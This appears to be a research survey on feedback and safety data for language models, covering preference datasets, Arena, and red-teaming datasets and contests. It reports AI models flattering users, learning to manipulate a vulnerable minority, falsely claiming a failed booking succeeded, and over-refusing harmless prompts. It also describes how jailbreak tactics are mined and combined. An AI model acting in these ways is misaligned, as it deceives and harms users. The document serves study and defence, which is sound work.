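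People may also sincerely like answers that are bad for them, which is a harder problem than biases in how they use the buttons. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective AI an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering one.

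Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user appeared to have already adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect the harms that people notice. The evidence is only observational. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better one.

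Rewarding a single signal can make harm look like progress. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, tested different rewards on simulated conversations. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the predicted gain in returning users achieved by a mix of 26 signals. Signs of distress also fell, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less, not feeling better. The mix of signals avoided this problem, and a model trained on it kept more users in a live test. Building such a mix takes detailed records of what users do after each answer, which a developer without a product doesn't have.

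### The flattering ChatGPT update

The best-known failure of this kind is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a test of the update without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

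Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before the launch, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

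OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when trial results look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, was more cautious. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Learning which users to manipulate

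Flattery is easy to notice when a model flatters everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model could learn to behave badly with only a few people. They repeatedly trained a safety-tuned version of Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users, played by other models.

In one scenario, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging it. In another, the user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use in the first scenario and claimed the trip was booked in the second.

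The researchers then changed the first scenario so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated the other 98% properly. A model that gives good advice to 100 people earns high ratings from 98 of them, so it can increase its total reward by telling the other two what they want to hear. A test on typical users would show almost nothing wrong, and the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

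The remedies were only partly effective. Raising the share of safety data in the training mix to as much as 75% reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although the model did better on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

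The researchers ran these experiments in a simulation they had designed so that harmful answers would earn good ratings. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in real products. The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2, including a version with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model can exploit paid annotators, but it usually knows nothing about the person judging it, so it cannot adapt to one annotator's weaknesses.

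### What corrections and reports add

A defender of deployment feedback could reply that live use also exposed most of these faults. Meta's live tests revealed the repeated farewells and the failure of version 12. User feedback helped OpenAI notice the flattery in GPT-4o and reverse the update within days.

This is a good argument for monitoring a product, but it doesn't justify using ratings as a reward. The argument is also strongest for faults that annoy people. Most of the users Sharma and colleagues identified as having acted on false beliefs showed no regret, so they had no reason to complain.

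Corrections are more useful, because they tell the developer what was wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an answer, and had models try to improve the answer with and without seeing the objection. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the objection and 70% when it didn't. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53% and 26%. An AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these real cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

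The models were revising single answers, which is easier than learning a lasting lesson. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages. Their method scores each word, or fragment of a word, in the original answer:

A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) )

Here x is the conversation so far, y_i is the word being scored, y_<i is the words before it in the answer, and o is the user's next message. The numerator is the model's probability for the word when that message is included, and the denominator is the probability without it. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint cuts the probability of an unwanted word from 0.8 to 0.2, the word's score is log(0.25), or −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. An unrelated follow-up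 barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

The researchers used 14,000 public conversations from WildChat and needed no ratings. On AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well a model follows instructions, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 and a version of Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model, from 50.4 to 51.8. However, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of such feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that AI judges have understated the benefit. When only the answer informed by the user's objection fixed the problem, their judge preferred it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

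None of these results measures safety, and training on users' corrections can also make a model less safe. If a user responds to a justified refusal with "just answer the question", the method trains the model to refuse less. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Someone still has to decide which complaints are right. Abuse reports have an advantage if staff check them against a written policy before using them for training, because the policy then determines what the model learns.

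### What an open developer misses

A small open developer could hardly copy Meta's experiment. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages. A public demo with 10,000 weekly users, each receiving 20 answers a week, would collect 200 hearts a week and need almost ten years to reach 100,000.

The lack of user ratings is a small loss for safety. Ratings could help the developer make its model more pleasant, but the evidence suggests they would also reward flattery and discourage justified refusals. Without ratings, the developer avoids one source of pressure to please users, and its model cannot learn which individuals are easiest to manipulate. The model can still pick up some of the same bias from votes on public comparison sites, where people also choose the answers they like.

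The lack of corrections and abuse reports is more serious. Public conversations contain plenty of corrections, but the ones in WildChat address mistakes made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A new model can learn from them to avoid those mistakes, though its own may go unreported. The developer also has no live traffic to show when an update has gone wrong, so it has to find more faults before release.

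## Can volunteers and public comparison sites supply enough preference data?

A developer without a popular product can still use human judgements published by others. Volunteers have written and ranked answers for open projects, visitors to public websites compare pairs of chatbots, and a few companies and universities have released comparisons they paid for. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and several public collections are larger, so quantity is no longer the main obstacle. But few of these comparisons concern safety, and some of the safety comparisons rank the wrong answer higher.

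### The main public collections

Most of the available preference data comes from six sources. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project, and Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a comparison site. The French Ministry of Culture runs a similar site, compar:IA. An academic team led from Oxford created PRISM and recorded who each participant was and what they valued. Meta published Community Alignment, and the chip maker NVIDIA publishes the HelpSteer series.

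| Source | Size | Contributors | Languages | Licence | Safety content | Still collecting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 208,584 messages; 13,854 complete conversation trees | Over 13,500 volunteers | 48% English and 21% Spanish in complete trees | Apache 2.0 | About 0.5% of user messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | No, ended November 2023 |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries | Almost all English | Open for prompts, non-commercial for models' answers | Participants held some conversations on controversial subjects | No, ended 2023 |
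| Arena | Over 82 million votes; early text releases of 33,000 and 100,000 conversations | Over 10 million users a month | 43.5% of prompts not in English in January 2025 | Varies by release | Whatever visitors type | Yes |
| compar:IA | Over 250,000 votes by February 2026 | Members of the public | About 89% French | French government open licence | Whatever visitors type | Yes, as of February 2026 |
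| Community Alignment | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Over 3,000 paid annotators in five countries | English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese | CC BY | Answers chosen to differ in values | No, released 2025 |
| HelpSteer | About 10,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, over 40,000 in HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | English and several others | CC BY | Judgements of helpfulness | Released in batches |

The sizes are not directly comparable because one OpenAssistant tree can contain many ranked answers, while an Arena vote compares two. The projects also have no common way of counting safety-relevant prompts, so the column for those prompts describes what each project offers.

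### How OpenAssistant's volunteers built conversation trees

OpenAssistant began in January 2023 as an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how it split the work into small tasks, so that a volunteer could do one and leave. The paracetamol question would have gone through these steps:

1. One volunteer writes the question. Many people enjoyed this task, so a lottery decided which prompts went forward.
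2. Others check the prompt for spam and breaches of the guidelines, and rate its quality. If it fails, the tree ends there.
3. Several volunteers each write an answer in the role of the assistant. Others, in the role of the user, write what might come next, such as a question about cold remedies. Because each message can have several replies, the conversation branches like a tree.
4. Volunteers label the replies for qualities such as politeness and harmlessness.
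5. Volunteers rank the competing answers to the same message.

The project used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule, to merge the rankings. The standard rule compares answers two at a time, accepts the largest majorities first, and skips any result that contradicts those already accepted. Suppose ten people rank three answers. They prefer the careful answer to a refusal by 7 to 3, the refusal to the bare figures by 7 to 3, and the bare figures to the careful answer by 6 to 4. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the weakest, the 6 to 4 result, which leaves the careful answer first and the bare figures last.

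Volunteers earned points for their work, and more if others ranked their answers highly. A "Trollboard" listed the volunteers who had received the most reports and negative labels, so that the few moderators knew whose work to check. Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to explain dangers in their answers and refuse only when a request was illegal or highly inappropriate. A volunteer following these guidelines would have answered the paracetamol question with a warning.

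OpenAssistant's first release contained 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. According to *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the final release had 70,642 trees, but 44,550 of them were single, unanswered prompts still waiting in the lottery. The complete trees had few messages outside a handful of languages, with 80 in Arabic and 24 in Korean.

Kilcher, one of the founders, announced the end of Open Assistant in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison (2023), the project ended because other teams were already training on the data and because running the servers and moderation had become more work than the founders could justify. In the online discussion *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership and communication. A project member replied that all the founders had other obligations and that too few qualified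 volunteers wanted to take over. More than 13,500 people had contributed, so the project was short of people to run it rather than contributors. Safety data needs this kind of upkeep more than most data does, because somebody has to moderate it and add new kinds of harmful request.

The data also had a technical weakness, because OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked answers written by people, whereas InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers written by the model in training. A reward model trained on the volunteers' rankings learns which human answers are better, but it may score a language model's mistakes inaccurately. Köpf and colleagues suspect this is one reason reinforcement learning helped less than it had for InstructGPT. After reinforcement learning, their 30-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 979 to 1068 on a chat rating but fell from 0.20 to 0.15 on a programming test.

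### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site gathered about 53,000 votes in its first three months. LMSYS, the group that ran it, reports that it published 33,000 of the conversations with their votes (LMSYS, 2023).

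A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Suppose A wins two battles in three against B, and B wins two in three against C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit both results. The formula predicts that A would beat C in 4 battles out of 5, even if the site has never compared the two. The site converts strengths to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, so a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of battles between the two.

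In a 2025 study of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues explain that these scores can become unreliable when the formula's assumptions fail. It assumes that the battles are an unbiased sample, that chains of shared opponents link all the models, and that the kind of task stays the same. If the site retires a model and visitors then start asking more programming questions, the retired model's score still reflects the old mix of prompts.

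A score is of little use for training. A developer needs the prompt, both answers and the vote, ideally with one answer from its own model. The dispute over who gets this data matters more to open developers than the ranking does.

### Who received the battle data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million battles with data on 243 models from 42 developers. It estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared in battles between January 2024 and early 2025. Closed models received 61.4% of the data, open-weight models 29.7%, and fully open models, counted separately, 8.9%. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%.

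Part of the gap exists because there were more closed models (119) than open-weight (83) or fully open ones (41). On average, a closed model still appeared about 1.4 times as often as an open-weight model and 2.4 times as often as a fully open one. The difference between large and small organisations was much greater. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times as much as Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley combined. Meta released open weights, so releasing them did not in itself keep a developer from getting data.

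Singh and colleagues identify several causes:

- The site showed some models far more often. On its busiest day a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.
- Large companies tested many unreleased versions. Meta had 27 on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.
- The site retired about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones, compared with 80% of closed ones.
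- A developer that served its own model to the site saw every prompt sent to it. If another company hosted the model, the developer had to rely on public data or ask for 20% of the data from its model's battles.

The 29.7% may overstate the share of the data that reached open-weight developers, because it measures how often their models took part in battles, and some of those models ran on other companies' servers.

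Singh and colleagues had a stake in the result, since most of them worked at Cohere, which had submitted open-weight models to Arena and believed the site showed them too rarely. Arena disputed the paper in a detailed reply. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open-source models because it left out open-weight families such as Llama. But the paper reports those families separately, and its two open groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any developer could test unreleased versions if there was capacity. These policies explain the imbalance but don't reduce it for a university laboratory.

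The two sides also disagreed about how useful the data is. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures, with 0%, 30% or 70% taken from Arena battles. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the resulting models won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, a relative gain of 112% from the first to the last. The benefit did not carry over to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

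Arena replied that GPT-4o, not human voters, had judged those comparisons, so the result is not evidence of how a model would rank on the site. This is a fair objection to using the 112% figure to predict rankings, but the experiment still suggests that seeing the site's prompts helps a model answer similar ones. Visitors also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

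### What changed when the site became a company

The site became a company in spring 2025. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to list retired models from June 2025 and, from July, to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard, with the names of the models. Outsiders can use these votes to recalculate the ranking, but they cannot train a chatbot on a vote without the conversation. LMArena said only that it might share some of the prompts and answers, where users had consented. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argued in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* that releasing everything would make the leaderboard fairer.

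The company began selling evaluations in September 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June, it reported $100 million in annualised revenue, more than 700 million conversations and more than 82 million votes, up from about 3 million votes in April 2025. Arena tells users on its help pages that their conversations may go into public research datasets and private evaluations for model developers, and says it removes identifying details. The site's visitors now produce far more feedback than OpenAssistant's volunteers did, but much of its commercial value depends on selling evaluations to companies that can pay.

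Arena's (2026) rules, updated in April, still allow some of the old imbalance. Publicly available models normally have equal chances of appearing, but the site can show new or leading ones more often. It reweights the votes so that this does not distort the scores, but developers whose models appear less often still collect fewer conversations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also guarantees that at least 20% of battles will involve only public models, so up to 80% can include unreleased ones.

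*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation in October 2026 and launched an Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. An index can show developers that a model behaves badly, but they would still need the conversations in which it did so to correct the behavior.

### Why the votes teach little about safety

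OpenAssistant's first release contained 91,829 messages written in the role of the user. If OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.5% of them, that would be about 460 messages, spread across categories from sexual content to violence. So few messages would hardly cover the ways people ask about even one danger.

Moderation removed some of the most useful cases. When moderators deleted a message, they also had to delete everything below it in the tree, even if it was acceptable, so deleting a hateful request also removed a well-written refusal. Deleted messages had an average toxicity of 4.6% on an automatic scale, compared with 1.0% for those kept. Moderation made the data safer to imitate but left fewer examples of how to respond to abuse. The project published 19,296 rejected messages in a separate file, though many were rejected for minor reasons such as a wrong language tag.

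Comparison sites have a different problem, because the person who asks the question also judges the answers. Suppose 1,000 votes follow requests for help with something harmful, and 70% of them favour the model that helps. A reward model trained on these votes would have 700 examples in favour of helping and 300 in favour of refusing. These numbers are invented, but the bias is plausible. Meta's classifier learned the same bias from hearts and gave low scores even to correct refusals.

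Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether one person should write the prompt and another compare the answers, to avoid rewarding flattery. OpenAssistant's small tasks made this separation easy. It would be impractical on Arena, where visitors want to continue their own conversations. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping Arena's realistic prompts and discarding the votes, but would still have to pay trained annotators to judge the answers against a written safety policy.

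Votes also reward style. Lambert lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the biases that pass from preference data into models. In 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to the site that differed from the one people could download. The operators later complained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder quotes the operators as calling such optimisation "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people. That argument is reasonable for tone or clarity but weak for safety, because voters can prefer a dangerous answer.

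The contributors are also unrepresentative. Of the OpenAssistant volunteers surveyed, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The true figures may differ, because only 270 people answered and all were recruited through the project's chat server. A small number of enthusiasts did much of the work. Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, and one early release of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions that mentioned *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer. Both groups may seldom ask the questions a worried parent or a frightened teenager would ask.

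A more balanced group would still disagree. Suppose 60% of votes come from a country where nine people in ten want a frank answer about drug use, and 40% from one where only two in ten do. In the pooled votes, 62% prefer the frank answer, and a reward model that doesn't distinguish between the two countries will favour it in both. Lambert's *Lecture 8* cites Arrow's theorem, which showed in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. Someone has to decide whose view of harm counts, or build a model that answers differently in different places.

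PRISM and Community Alignment are more useful here than the larger sites because they record who made each choice. Meta's researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models. Voters cannot show that they wanted something else if every answer on offer reflects much the same values, so the team deliberately generated sets of differing answers for Community Alignment. compar:IA adds data in French, which matters because a model tuned mainly on English may misread a warning sign in another language.

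The best-documented training experiments with OpenAssistant and Arena data do not show whether such data is enough for safety tuning. Köpf and colleagues compared their models on general ability, chat quality and programming, and Singh and colleagues used the Arena prompts and MMLU. None of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or handles the paracetamol question well. Köpf and colleagues noticed that their models followed the guidelines closely, but gave no safety score. They warned that the models might behave unsafely and recommended them only for academic research.

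### What human preferences cost

A developer that wants comparisons involving its own model, on prompts it chooses, usually has to buy them. LMSYS cited an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2 in 2023. Meta collected roughly 1.4 million comparisons, which implies a rough price of just under $6 each. Judgements from clinicians or weapons experts would cost far more.

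Buying preference data is difficult even for developers who can afford it. Even the $500,000 contracts that Lambert describes suit only teams that already have a working training pipeline. Vendors favour large customers and famous names, though they often discount the first batches to attract new customers. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. The standard terms also often forbid the buyer to publish the data, so an open developer may pay for comparisons that it cannot share.

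Lambert writes in the book that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. In the lecture, Lambert says that very few open models do this and calls HelpSteer the best example. The difference probably depends on how much of the collection process a developer must publish to count. Either way, outsiders can seldom check how annotators' instructions affected an open model's behaviour, even when they can download its weights.

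NVIDIA paid for comparisons and let others use them, including commercially. Its annotators mainly judged how helpful answers were, so teaching a model to refuse requires other data. At the Llama 2 price, 10,000 safety comparisons would cost about $60,000, which a public consortium could afford. The consortium would still need realistic harmful prompts and people qualified to say which answer was safe.

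## Can shared red-teaming datasets keep up with new attacks?

Shared collections of attacks can supply the harmful prompts that preference datasets lack, and an open developer can download hundreds of thousands of these prompts for free. Training on them makes a model much better at refusing the attacks in the collection, but gives weaker protection against newer ones. The newest attacks come from contests whose organisers keep most of the results private.

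### What each record contains

A record in a red-teaming dataset begins with a prompt intended to make a model misbehave. Many records add the model's answer and a label for whether it was harmful, and some include the safe answer the model should have given. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the model refused. The refusal label is needed to detect over-refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a program, a refusal and a correct answer are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them.

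A developer can pair each harmful prompt with a safe answer and fine-tune a model to imitate those answers, or train a separate classifier to recognise harmful prompts and answers. The developer can also keep the prompts out of training and use them to test a model, usually by measuring the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. A prompt used in training makes a poor test, because a model that has learned the right response to it will pass even if it is no safer on other prompts.

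### Attacks mined from real chats

Anthropic released an early collection of 38,961 attacks in 2022, but few developers used it as a shared test. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, looked at prominent models from nine companies and found published results on these attacks for only three models, all from Anthropic.

The attacks were also fairly simple. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at Ai2, the University of Washington and elsewhere, counted an average of 1.8 jailbreak tactics per prompt in a sample of Anthropic's public safety data. Attacks from real chats averaged 6.3, though the researchers had selected those for their success against a model.

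To find the real attacks, the team searched WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, for conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They gave each prompt to a lightly safety-tuned model and kept the ones that drew a harmful answer, about 16,850 in all. After reading roughly 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to search the rest, which extended the list to about 5,700 distinct tactics. Nobody had asked these users to break a chatbot, so the tactics reflect what people try on their own.

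The next step was to turn the tactics into training data. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 plainly harmful requests, and language models rewrote them as jailbreaks, each combining two to seven random tactics. Two filters removed rewrites that had gone off topic or were no longer harmful.

Training on these harmful prompts alone would teach a model to refuse anything that looked suspicious, so the researchers added harmless prompts that resemble them. Some are ordinary questions that contain alarming words, and others are innocent questions phrased like jailbreaks. The dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers, about 133,000 of them harmful and 129,000 harmless.

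The team fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 300,000 general examples, with or without 200,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak. They also trained versions on parts of the dataset and on older public safety data:

| Safety data added | Success of direct harmful requests | Success of WildJailbreak-style attacks | Success of older jailbreak templates | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
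|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |

When the training data left out harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, the model refused more than half of such prompts. Training on direct requests did little to prepare the model for disguised ones. Training on the full dataset had only a small effect on general ability, with scores falling from 75.9 to 74.6 on one chat test and rising from 5.84 to 6.29 on another.

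The 1.7% figure overstates the model's robustness, because the same process produced the test prompts and the training prompts. The 14.0% figure better indicates how the model would handle attacks from other sources, though people had already been sharing those templates for some time.

Rao and colleagues used the same method to train a classifier, also called WildGuard. Their 87,000 training examples included prompts from Anthropic's 2022 release. GPT-4 supplied many of the labels, and human annotators agreed with 92% of its labels for prompts but only 82% for answers. Using WildGuard as a filter around a model cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%, but like any system-level safeguard, it has no effect when someone runs the model without it.

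### Contests as a source of new attacks

Old chats contain only the attacks people thought to try on older chatbots, but contests can direct attackers at current models. The AI Village has held public red-teaming exercises at DEF CON, a hacker convention. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists these exercises among several efforts that have together produced millions of attack attempts.

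OpenAI ran a red-teaming contest when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Weedon's *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025) reports that it offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unidentified flaws. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. An event listing, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, says that each team could submit up to five issues and should upload its findings as a dataset. If there were about 600 entries, they would contain at most 3,000 issues, spread over hundreds of files.

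This is far smaller than WildJailbreak, but each finding comes with an explanation and instructions for reproducing it. Anyone can also download the same model and check that an attack works, which is impossible once a company has changed a hosted model.

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests continually on a site called Arena, which is separate from the chatbot comparison site of the same name. Participants try to break models whose identities are hidden from them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and over $1 million in prizes. Three of the challenges give an idea of the scale:

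| Challenge | Models | Participants | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming, March–April 2025 | 22 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection, reported in March 2026 | 13 | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 26 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 |

The last row counts individual messages, while the other two rows count whole sessions, so the success rates are not comparable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports $171,800 in prize money for the first challenge. The second challenge paid $40,000, and in October 2026 Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge, its largest yet. In the Hazard Hunt, only 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, broke any model.

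Attackers show little sign of running out of ideas. In the second challenge, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts continued. A few people can also have a large effect. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 near-identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

### Why organisers keep attacks private

An open developer would benefit most from attacks that still work on the strongest models, but organisers have good reasons to withhold those. After the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and 95 attacks. All 95 had worked against Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and failed against every closed model.

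Partner companies received all the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones. The British and American government AI security institutes received everything. Other developers can ask to have a model tested on the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks, which would give them a score but no new training data.

Publishing only those 95 attacks protects people who use closed models, but it leaves open-weight developers with some of the weaker attacks. When the researchers reran the benchmark, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen never succeeded against Opus 4.5. A developer who trained on the public attacks could therefore remain exposed to stronger ones that its larger competitors had already seen.

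Developers can pay to narrow this gap. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red teaming that gives customers transcripts and raw attempt data. A university group would have to pay for this as well as for annotators.

Keeping test attacks private also keeps the results meaningful. Suppose a public test contains 100 attacks and 40 of them succeed against a model. If the developer trains the next version on all 100, it may resist every one, while 40 of the next 100 new attacks still succeed. Developers can also train on test attacks by accident, because datasets include material from one another, as WildGuard does from Anthropic's release. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to prevent such training.

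MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, similarly withholds the attack prompts used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) to discourage overfitting and avoid distributing working jailbreaks. Approved auditors can still examine the evidence.

As a compromise, the consortium's general safety test divides more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can learn from the practice set, and they are scored on the official one. This works well for ordinary harmful requests, which change little, but a practice set of jailbreaks would need constant replacement.

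### How quickly old attacks lose their value

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, then trained a detector on only the first month of data. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining largely solved the problem. The detector learned from its own labels for each week's prompts, with no further human help. With one false alarm allowed per thousand harmless prompts, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually, and the researchers warn that it fails when a completely new kind appears.

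This remedy requires prompts from users every week, so the host of an open-weight model has to do the retraining. A host can update a detector far more often than it can update the model.

More recent tests found much larger failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open classifiers on public prompts and on 145 new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% on the public prompts to 41.5% on the new ones, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it was already much less accurate than the other two on the public prompts.

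These falls probably exaggerate the effect of age. Young wrote the new prompts in a different style, presenting requests as business or research, and it is debatable whether some of them are harmful. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would think a model should answer. The public set also included hundreds of harmless prompts, which most of the classifiers handled easily, whereas nearly all the new prompts were supposed to be harmful. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove the classifiers had trained on the public tests.

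*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even starker case, in which one detector scored a perfect 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0 on 200 examples it had not seen. Here too, memorisation may not be the cause. The unseen examples came from JailbreakBench, whose prompts Young describes as blunt requests, and a detector built to spot disguised requests could miss those.

The attacks are also less effective against newer models. Those in the benchmark from the 2026 contest succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Part of the difference arises because participants had developed some of the attacks on the older model.

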